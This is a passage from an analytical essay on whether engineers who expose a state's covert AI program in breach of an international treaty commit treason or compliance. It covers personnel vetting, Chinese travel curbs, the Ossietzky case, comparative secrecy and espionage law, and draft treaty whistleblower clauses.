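- The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or disable its safeguards would face something close to the government's own guidelines, with continuous vetting.

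Others want the government to do more. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that it directly help the most advanced AI data centers screen personnel, which would include people like the hypothetical engineer. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that protecting the leading laboratories is a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* objects that Google DeepMind's published plan for some of its most dangerous future models would not protect them against insiders.

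Companies also screen and monitor staff on their own initiative. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict vetting and monitors insider risk, and it has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its staff, as Constantin reports. In its securities filing, the company warned of job applicants with false identities.

These measures all target theft and espionage. A government that honored an AI treaty would want them too, since a stolen model could end up in a program unknown to inspectors, so a treaty couldn't sensibly ban vetting. It could forbid officials from asking applicants whether they would speak to the inspectorate, but a state that was already cheating might ask anyway.

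#### Travel limits in China

China requires important AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before traveling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that some have had to hand their passports to their employers. China had long placed similar limits on nuclear scientists, university researchers and staff of state-owned companies, according to the South Korean report *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026).

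In September the approvals reportedly began to cover the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. A Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), attributes the tighter rules to fears of losing technology and talent, which had grown after Meta bought the Chinese company Manus. (Beijing later forced Meta to undo the purchase.)

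New exit rules for all Chinese citizens took effect on September 15. The government can now stop people from leaving if it thinks they endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Citizens who harm national security while abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. A provincial government can make this decision once a Chinese embassy or consulate has verified the conduct, according to the human rights organization HRIC (2026). Analysts told AFP that the rules are vague enough to cover a wide range of people.

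Travel limits make it harder for someone who would disclose to reach a foreign recipient, but they don't identify that person. They would have blocked the route Vladimir Pasechnik took when he defected on a business trip to Paris. Limits on relatives' travel go further, because an engineer who did get out might have to leave a spouse and children behind. An inspectorate with an office inside the country would be less affected, if engineers could get to it. According to the Ukrainian account, the rules may also push ambitious researchers to leave China early in their careers. The state would lose talent, but people who left before they knew any secrets would have nothing to disclose.

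### What would a loyal team cost?

A state that hired only people it considered safe would lose many of its best researchers. Just Security cites a 2023 CSET estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Even so, eleven US senators urged the Energy Department in January 2026 to ban Chinese citizens from its national laboratories, New Kerala's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* (2026) reports. They argued that vetting was not enough because Chinese law requires citizens to assist their country's intelligence services.

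Anthropic briefly experienced such an exclusion in June 2026. The Commerce Department told the company it needed a license to give any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the restriction on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation.

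Bringing in cleared people from elsewhere would be slow. The vast majority of American experts in AI security work outside the government, and existing hiring and clearance procedures can't bring them in quickly during a crisis, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a federal advisory committee on protecting secrets in industry, a contractors' representative complained that clearance decisions were taking longer.

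The pool of candidates could shrink quickly. As a rough calculation, suppose a country has 3,000 researchers good enough for a covert program. Excluding the 70 percent born or educated abroad leaves 900. A polygraph that wrongly fails 16 percent of loyal people leaves about 756. If only 38 percent of those feel positive about defense work, as in the CSET survey, about 287 remain, and all of them already have jobs. The percentages come from different groups and the filters probably overlap, since people born in a country may be more willing to work on its defense, so the true number could be considerably higher. China would lose far fewer people by excluding foreigners.

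Vetting would delay a program less if it needed only a few dozen people, and the delay will keep shrinking as AI systems do more of the engineering. In the meantime, a treaty that relies on insiders to report violations could slow a cheating state even if none of them did, because the state would have to exclude many of the people who could build the system fastest.

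## Is exposing a breach of a ratified treaty treason or compliance?

Exposing a breach can be both treason and compliance. An engineer who reported a covert AI program would help the treaty work as intended. In most countries, the same report would probably also be a serious crime, because ratification binds the state but doesn't permit its citizens to reveal secrets. The seriousness of the crime depends largely on who receives the report. Germany protects the exposure of illegal arms programs more explicitly than most countries do. It passed the law that does so decades after its highest court sent an editor to prison for such an exposure.

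### The Ossietzky case

The Versailles treaty forbade Germany to keep an air force after the First World War. In March 1929 the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article by the journalist Walter Kreiser alleging that two supposedly civilian aviation units were secretly military. Kreiser wrote that officials had moved and renamed one of them, "Department M," to keep members of parliament from noticing that M could stand for "military." Each unit had thirty to forty aircraft, some of which were at times outside Germany.

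In November 1931 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, convicted Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, of betraying military secrets and sentenced each to 18 months in prison. The judges treated the article as true, relying on a military expert who testified that both units were disguised parts of the armed forces.

A later decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (1992), preserves the court's reasoning. The earlier court reasoned that foreign intelligence services could send agents to the airfields and foreign armies could adjust their plans. The accusation that Germany was violating the treaty could also have unwelcome diplomatic consequences. The court held that nobody had a right to denounce a breach of international law in public, because every citizen owed loyalty to their own country. A citizen who wanted the law obeyed could turn only to the domestic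 authorities responsible for it.

*Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (Tscheu, 2026) shows that the Reichsgericht had been developing this position for years. In 1923 it convicted the journalist Walter Oehme, reasoning that the Versailles treaty bound states and not their citizens. In 1928 it faulted two other journalists for publishing their claims without first taking them to the authorities. Their lawyers answered that the defense ministry never responded to such reports, and according to the ministry's own minutes, the minister conceded that the problem had existed under his predecessor. The court convicted the journalists anyway. An engineer whose managers had approved a breach would likewise have to complain first to the people responsible for it.

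By 1929 the secret work was illegal under German law as well as under the treaty. Decrees from 1926 made building aircraft for military purposes a crime, punishable by up to three months in prison. Ossietzky was sentenced to 18 months for exposing the program. According to a defense lawyer's courtroom notes, the judges accepted that the army's leaders could feel obliged to build an air force for national defense. They had in effect accepted the argument that the manager gives the engineer. So even when a treaty's limits are part of domestic law, a person who reports a breach can still be unprotected.

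The prosecution also confirmed the story. *The New York Evening Post* pointed out that by convicting the two men, the court had in effect admitted that German civil aviation was a cover. Germany's Foreign Office had foreseen this problem and spent much of the 1920s getting such cases delayed or dropped. Ludwig Ebermayer, the chief prosecutor, had argued in 1922 that a prosecution did more damage than the disclosure, since it suggested that the government had something to hide. Tscheu cites a count of only eleven Reichsgericht cases in which journalists were convicted of this kind of treason. A government running a covert AI program would face the same problem, and might prefer to charge the engineer with something unrelated.

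An AI insider might fare worse or better in court than Ossietzky and Kreiser did. They were journalists who had promised the state nothing, whereas the engineer has signed a secrecy agreement and would probably get less sympathy. But the victors of the war had imposed the Versailles treaty on Germany, and by the early 1930s much of the German public supported breaking it. Judges might be more sympathetic to someone who exposed a breach of a treaty that their own government had negotiated and parliament had approved.

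#### Why the courts refused a retrial

Ossietzky left prison under an amnesty in December 1932. He later won the Nobel Peace Prize, and died in 1938 from the effects of Gestapo imprisonment. His daughter asked for a retrial to clear his name, but a Berlin court refused in 1991. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) dismissed her appeal in December 1992.

The BGH did not approve of the 1931 judgment. It held that it could not review the legal reasoning, because German procedure allows a retrial for new facts or evidence but not for a mistake of law, however bad. The daughter therefore had to show that the facts in the article had not been secret. Two historians supported her claim that the French army already knew them, but neither could prove it. The French intelligence report they relied on was dated six days after the article appeared, and one of the historians concluded that the article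 had added details to what the Allies knew.

She also accused the judges of 1931 of deliberately misapplying the law. The BGH ruled that she had raised this too late and that it would have failed anyway, because by the standards of the time it was "not completely untenable" to think that an illegal secret was still a secret. The conviction stood, although Ossietzky's reputation had recovered long before. Being right about a breach may never bring legal vindication, so insiders need protection in place before they speak.

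### What German law allows today

West Germany rewrote its treason law in 1968, two years after its Constitutional Court distinguished journalists who publish secrets from agents who betray them. A government bulletin said that the Ossietzky case could not happen again, according to *Aus der Chronik des Nobelpreises für Carl von Ossietzky* (1969). That is true for a journalist like Ossietzky, but less clearly so for an engineer who exposes a secret program.

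Section 93 of the Criminal Code (juris English translation, as of 2024) defines a state secret as something that only a limited number of people can access and that must be kept from foreign powers to prevent serious harm to the country's external security. Section 93(2) excludes facts that violate "international arms control agreements when kept secret from the treaty partners," so a newspaper that printed such facts would not be revealing a state secret.

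Section 97a limits that protection. Anyone who passes such an illegal secret to a foreign power or its intermediary, and thereby creates a risk of serious harm to external security, faces the same punishment as a traitor. The sentence is at least one year in prison, or five years to life in especially serious cases, which typically include the abuse of a position of trust.

The parliamentary committee that drafted these sections explained the combination in the Bundestag's *Drucksache V/2860*. It wanted the public to be able to discuss a hidden violation whatever the publisher's motive, but it thought even illegal secrets needed protection against someone who secretly gave them to a foreign state. Unlike a newspaper report, which lets the government respond and voters judge, a private message to a rival gives the rival an advantage that nobody at home knows about.

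For the engineer, this produces an odd ranking of choices. Telling a newspaper about the data center could be lawful, while telling the rival's embassy the same thing could bring a life sentence. The law does not mention an inspectorate at all. Three readings seem possible:

- The inspectorate is not a foreign power. The breach is not a state secret either, so a report to the inspectorate is no more treasonable than an article.
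- The inspectorate is an intermediary of foreign powers, because it will pass a confirmed breach on to the other parties. The engineer is then liable under section 97a if the report creates a risk of serious harm.
- The inspectorate is neither, but the engineer still breaks other rules, such as the separate law on official secrets.

The first reading fits the purpose of the reform better. Germany would have agreed to the inspectorate's role when it joined the treaty, and an inspection is not the kind of hidden advantage that worried the committee. The committee also observed that a secret may be harmless in the hands of one power and dangerous in the hands of another, and this would help an engineer who went to a neutral body. But no court has settled the point, so an engineer who relied on this reading would risk years in prison.

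Section 93(2) covers arms control agreements, and a court might decide that a cap on computing power for civilian data centers is not arms control. The exception also covers only breaches that the treaty partners do not know about, a condition the committee included so that parties could quietly tolerate departures from an outdated treaty. If the rival's spies had already discovered the data center, its existence might count as a state secret again, and the engineer could not know whether they had.

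#### What if the engineer is wrong?

If the treaty contains a confidential exemption and the data center is using it, the engineer has revealed a real state secret in the mistaken belief that it concerned a violation. Under section 97b, people who make this mistake escape punishment only if they cannot be blamed for it, meant to stop the supposed violation and chose an appropriate means. Disclosure is normally not appropriate unless the person has first asked a member of parliament for help. Officials, soldiers and others under a special duty of secrecy must also have gone to a superior.

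The Bundestag committee expected people to make inquiries and examine their suspicion thoroughly before acting. That is reasonable for a journalist, but in a compartmented program, checking a suspicion can break the rules, and colleagues may notice a visit to a member of parliament. The engineer has at least spoken to a manager, which might meet part of the requirement.

### How other countries would treat the same report

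No other country in the comparison below has an exception as specific as Germany's. The maximum penalties apply to the most serious form of the offense, and actual sentences could be much lower.

| | Does it help that the secret is illegal? | How might the law treat an inspectorate? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes for publication, no for telling a foreign power | Unclear | Life |
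| United States | Rarely | As an unauthorized recipient, with mostly foreign staff | Life, or death in some espionage cases |
| United Kingdom | There is no public interest defense | As an unauthorized recipient, but not a foreign power | 2 years, or life if the aim was to benefit a foreign power |
| Russia | On paper | The treason article names international organizations | Life |
| China | No clear exception | As an organization outside China | Life, or death in the gravest cases |

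#### The United States

An American engineer who exposed such a breach would probably not be guilty of treason. The Constitution limits treason to waging war against the United States or helping its enemies, and lawyers generally take "enemies" to mean states or groups engaged in open hostilities, which excludes a rival in peacetime. Even Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, were convicted of conspiracy to commit espionage rather than treason.

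The main legal danger to an insider is the Espionage Act of 1917. One part punishes giving national defense information to anyone not entitled to receive it, with up to ten years in prison for each count. Another part carries much heavier penalties for giving such information to a foreign government, its representatives or its citizens, with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court held that helping a foreign nation is enough, even without injury to the United States. Many of an inspectorate's inspectors would be foreign citizens, and a confirmed breach would help the rival by design, so a prosecutor could bring the heavier charge even though the inspectorate is not a government.

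The engineer might point out that the secret should never have been classified. A 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law. But the order creates no right that an employee can enforce in court, and an official can always claim that the purpose was to protect national security. The Espionage Act also protects "national defense" information, whether or not an official classified it properly. Judges in leak cases have generally kept defendants from arguing to a jury that they acted in the public interest.

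An American court also might not treat a breach of the treaty as a "violation of law." The Constitution calls treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows that an individual may be unable to enforce one in court. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States violated a treaty by failing to tell José Medellín and other Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate, and that American courts must review their cases. The Supreme Court agreed that the ruling bound the United States internationally but held that it had no force in domestic courts, and Texas executed Medellín that August. The Court reasoned that the relevant treaties were not "self-executing" and that Congress had passed no law to carry them out.

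An AI treaty would probably work the same way. If it obliged each state to protect people who report violations, but Congress never passed the necessary law, the United States could still prosecute those people, even though each prosecution would violate the treaty.

#### The United Kingdom and the Strasbourg court

British courts do not enforce a treaty until Parliament has written it into law. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for members of the intelligence services to disclose anything about their work without permission. For most other officials and government contractors, unauthorised disclosure is a crime only if it is damaging. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

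David Shayler, a former officer of the domestic intelligence service MI5, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 and argued that he had exposed wrongdoing. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the act contains no public interest defense. It found the act compatible with free expression because Shayler could have complained to designated officials, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. The Lords assumed that at least one of those officials would be willing to act, the same assumption the Reichsgericht made in 1928. Shayler later received six months in prison.

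The case of Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals intelligence agency, was closer to the engineer's. In 2003 she leaked an American request for help spying on United Nations delegations before the Iraq war. Such spying arguably violated treaties on diplomatic relations. Prosecutors charged her but dropped the case in 2004, as her lawyers prepared to argue that the leak was necessary to prevent an unlawful war. The British government may have feared what a trial would reveal, as Germany's Foreign Office had.

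The UK's National Security Act 2023 introduced a maximum sentence of life in prison for disclosing protected information in order to harm the country's safety or interests, if the person acts for a foreign power or intends to benefit one. Its definition of a foreign power covers governments, their agencies and their ruling parties, but not international organizations. An engineer who reported a breach to an international inspectorate would therefore have a good argument against this charge, but one who reported it to a foreign embassy would not.

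Insiders in the 46 countries covered by the European Court of Human Rights have more hope. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the court ruled for a press officer fired for giving a newspaper two letters that showed political pressure on prosecutors. The judges set out what to weigh in such cases: whether the person had another effective channel, how much the public needed the information, whether it was authentic, how much harm the disclosure did, the person's motives and the severity of the punishment.

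In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights applied this approach to state secrets. Constantin Bucur, who worked in the phone-monitoring department of a Romanian intelligence service, noticed signs of illegal wiretaps on journalists and politicians. He told his superior, who reprimanded him. He then told a member of the parliamentary oversight committee, and finally the press. The court found that his conviction violated his freedom of expression. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), it also protected an employee who had revealed tax arrangements that were legal but of public interest.

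By these standards, the engineer has a strong case, because the evidence is authentic, the matter is grave and the managers already know. The state would answer that the harm to national security was grave too. None of the three cases involved a report to an international inspectorate, though the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to share information "regardless of frontiers." Protection can also come late. Bucur went to the press in 1996 and won 17 years later. The court also has no authority over the United States or China, and Russia left its jurisdiction in 2022.

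#### Russia and China

Russia's treason law comes closest to explicitly covering what the engineer did. Article 275 of the Criminal Code covers passing state secrets to a foreign state, "an international or foreign organization," or their representatives. Parliament added international organizations in 2012 and raised the maximum penalty to life imprisonment in 2023. A report to an inspectorate would fit this wording, so prosecutors would not have to argue that the inspectorate was an agent of the rival.

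Other Russian laws support the opposite conclusion. The constitution gives ratified treaties priority over ordinary statutes, and the law on state secrets forbids officials to classify facts about illegal acts by the authorities. Such arguments sometimes had a chance in the 1990s. The authorities arrested Vil Mirzayanov after his 1992 article on chemical weapons, tried him in secret and dropped the case in 1994. Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer who had helped a Norwegian environmental group document nuclear waste from submarines, was acquitted of treason in 1999, partly because prosecutors had relied on secret decrees. An insider today would be unlikely to get a similar result, because treason prosecutions have multiplied since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

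In China, Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally provides state secrets or intelligence to an organization or person outside the country. The usual sentence is five to ten years but can rise to life, and a separate article allows the death penalty for the gravest cases. Reporting to an inspectorate's office in Beijing might still count as providing secrets to a foreign organization, because counterespionage rules issued in 2017 treated the local branches of foreign organizations as foreign. The constitution does not settle whether treaties override domestic law. The engineer's best defense would be that a report to the inspectorate was not "illegal," but only a new law or a clear official instruction could establish that.

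#### Vanunu's sentence

Even publication can count as treason. Mordechai Vanunu went to a newspaper, not a hostile state, yet Israeli agents lured him to Rome in 1986 and abducted him. A court convicted him of treason and espionage and sentenced him to 18 years, more than 11 of which he spent in solitary confinement. Unlike the engineer, Vanunu could not claim to be enforcing a treaty. But states that regard a weapons program as essential to their survival have shown they will go to great lengths to punish its exposure.

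### What an implementing law would have to include

Existing treaties offer little to copy for protecting people who report breaches. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to make the banned activities a crime for people on its territory, but it has no clause protecting those who report them. The UN Convention against Corruption obliges states only to "consider" protecting people who report corruption, and only when they report to the competent authorities.

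Ossietzky's case shows that outlawing the breach is not enough. A law that made disclosure to an inspectorate safe would need at least these provisions:

- Facts about a breach of the treaty are not state secrets, whether or not a court would call the treaty arms control and whether or not other parties already know.
- The inspectorate is an authorized recipient, and is neither a foreign power nor an intermediary of one.
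- A reasonable belief is sufficient, so that an engineer who misreads chip traffic does not go to prison for the error.
- Nobody has to complain internally first if their superiors ordered or approved the work.
- The protection overrides espionage, secrecy and export laws as well as private contracts.

The law could also protect only disclosures that an inspectorate needs, such as a data center's location and computing power, and exclude the model's weights and training methods. That would answer much of the objection that such a law invites espionage.

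A government that planned to cheat could pass all of these protections and ignore them. Still, legal protection could affect an insider's decision without being certain. In the earlier expected-cost example, the engineer weighed an expected gain of 15 against an expected loss of 20 and stayed silent. If the law removed the whole penalty whenever the courts honored it, the engineer would disclose if they thought the courts were more than 25 percent likely to do so. Countries with independent judges might well meet that threshold. In other countries, protection would have to come from abroad.

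### The whistleblower clauses in a draft AI treaty

The most detailed attempt to write such protection into an AI treaty comes from people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written by members of its staff, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, somewhat less than some well-known models of 2025 had used, and would rely partly on whistleblowers to find hidden chips and forbidden research. The protection clauses themselves are in *Article X* of a draft treaty published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

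The article covers almost anyone who could know about a breach, including employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, along with relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of them. They must act in good faith and provide credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. The hypothetical engineer clearly qualifies.

States would have to prohibit and prevent retaliation, including criminal charges, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. Secrecy agreements that forbid protected disclosures would be void. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty, which would give the other parties a reason to object even if they cannot prove the original breach. States would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, issue them travel documents and coordinate their safe passage.

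These terms are much stronger than any in existing arms treaties, but their effect would depend on domestic law. The article requires states to prohibit retaliation rather than prohibiting it directly, so after *Medellín* an American court would probably not enforce it until Congress had acted. The article explicitly voids contracts but does not mention espionage or state secrets laws. Its ban on criminal action surely covers charges under those laws, but a prosecutor could argue that the state was punishing the theft of secrets rather than the report.

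The article protects people who inform the inspectorate "or a Party." On a plain reading, the engineer could walk into the rival's embassy, describe the data center and remain protected. Germany could punish the same act as treason under section 97a. The wording is broad because an inspectorate may be slow, infiltrated or out of reach. But it removes the clearest difference between a whistleblower and a spy, and gives governments their best reason to reject the clause. A narrower version could protect disclosure to another state only if the inspectorate had failed to respond or the insider could not reach it.

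Inspecting the site that the engineer reported would require a majority vote of the treaty's executive council. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China be its first members. If they were the only members and each had one vote, a majority would mean both, so the accused state could block the inspection that the engineer had risked prison to bring about. Adding members or taking away the accused state's vote would fix this. Once the council approved an inspection, the state would have 24 hours to open the site, and inspectors could watch it in the meantime. That is too little time to remove a large data center, although engineers could delete records.

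Safe passage to asylum helps most when an insider has already left the country. In a partial precedent, the UN Security Council authorized weapons inspectors in 2002 to interview Iraqi scientists abroad and to help their families leave with them. Inspectors held some private interviews inside Iraq, but they had apparently taken nobody abroad when the war began in March 2003. A state that requires AI specialists to hand in their passports could obstruct safe passage under the AI treaty just as easily, though the other parties would see each refusal.

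The article promises "incentives" without mentioning money. A reward on the scale of Szilard's million dollars would help technicians who stand to lose their livelihood. But it would also let the accused state say the engineer had sold out the country, particularly if the rival funded the inspectorate, and colleagues who might have forgiven an act of conscience could believe this. A payment that only replaced lost salary and covered legal costs, from a fund to which all parties contribute, would look less like buying a defection, but it would attract fewer people.

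### Who may decide when secrecy ends?

Laws can settle what happens to the engineer, but people could still disagree about whether the disclosure was loyal.

The case for disclosure starts from the fact that the government signed the treaty and, in a democracy, elected representatives approved it. The officials who run the covert program have overridden that decision. An engineer who reports them is passing on a fact about whether the state is keeping its word, not imposing a private opinion about AI policy. Ebermayer took a similar view of the Treaty of Versailles in 1922, writing that Germany's real interest lay in fulfilling its obligations as completely as possible and admitting where it had fallen short.

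A year later the Reichsgericht rejected this reasoning in Oehme's case, declaring that for a citizen, "the good of his own state is his highest commandment." That sounds authoritarian today, but French and Belgian troops were then occupying the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, over unpaid reparations, and news of secret recruitment could have given France a pretext to go further. Exposing a covert AI program could be just as dangerous. Scher and colleagues list disrupting a forbidden project among the ways to enforce their agreement, so an engineer's report could lead to sabotage or an attack on the engineer's own country. Fear of that outcome, rather than cowardice or nationalism, could keep an engineer silent.

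Defenders of secrecy also argue that no individual should be able to end it, since each knows only some of the facts. If forty people each felt free to decide, the most impulsive of them would decide for everyone. This argument is powerful against leaking to the press or helping a rival, but weaker against reporting to an inspectorate, because the engineer then decides only that someone else should investigate. The state has already agreed to let the inspectors judge its compliance, and they can dismiss a mistaken report without publishing it.

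International law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other side, so the manager could reply that the rival broke the treaty first and it no longer binds anyone. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the state must normally notify the other parties, give its reasons and wait at least three months unless the matter is especially urgent. A government that keeps its own program secret has not suspended the treaty, so the program is still a breach even if everything the government believes about the rival is true. The government may have an understandable reason for secrecy, such as protecting a spy who discovered the rival's program, but that is a reason to hide the source, not its own program.

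Most legal systems expect a loyal person to try domestic remedies first. If a minister could stop the program quietly, that would spare the country an international scandal. But the expectation is unfair when every available official has already approved the program. Bucur's case suggests a sensible compromise, in which insiders must try a channel only if it has a real chance of working.

People also disagree about whether a loyal dissenter should stay and accept punishment. Ossietzky could have fled before his sentence began in May 1932, as Kreiser had. He chose prison, saying he would "remain a living demonstration against a judgment from the highest court," as McQueen (2024) recounts in *The Atavist Magazine*. Kreiser, writing from France, published accounts of the secret trial. When a German newspaper reprinted them before a disarmament conference, pro-republic members of parliament accused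 the paper of supplying French nationalists with material. By staying, Ossietzky made it much harder to call him a foreign agent.

It would be wrong to demand the same of every insider. Ossietzky was a famous editor whose supporters gathered to see him off, and the public already knew what he had published. A state could arrest an unknown engineer before the report reached anyone, then try them in secret. Seeking asylum may then be the only way to preserve the evidence, even if it makes the engineer look like a defector. The engineer's loyalty is better judged by what they hand over than by where they go afterwards.
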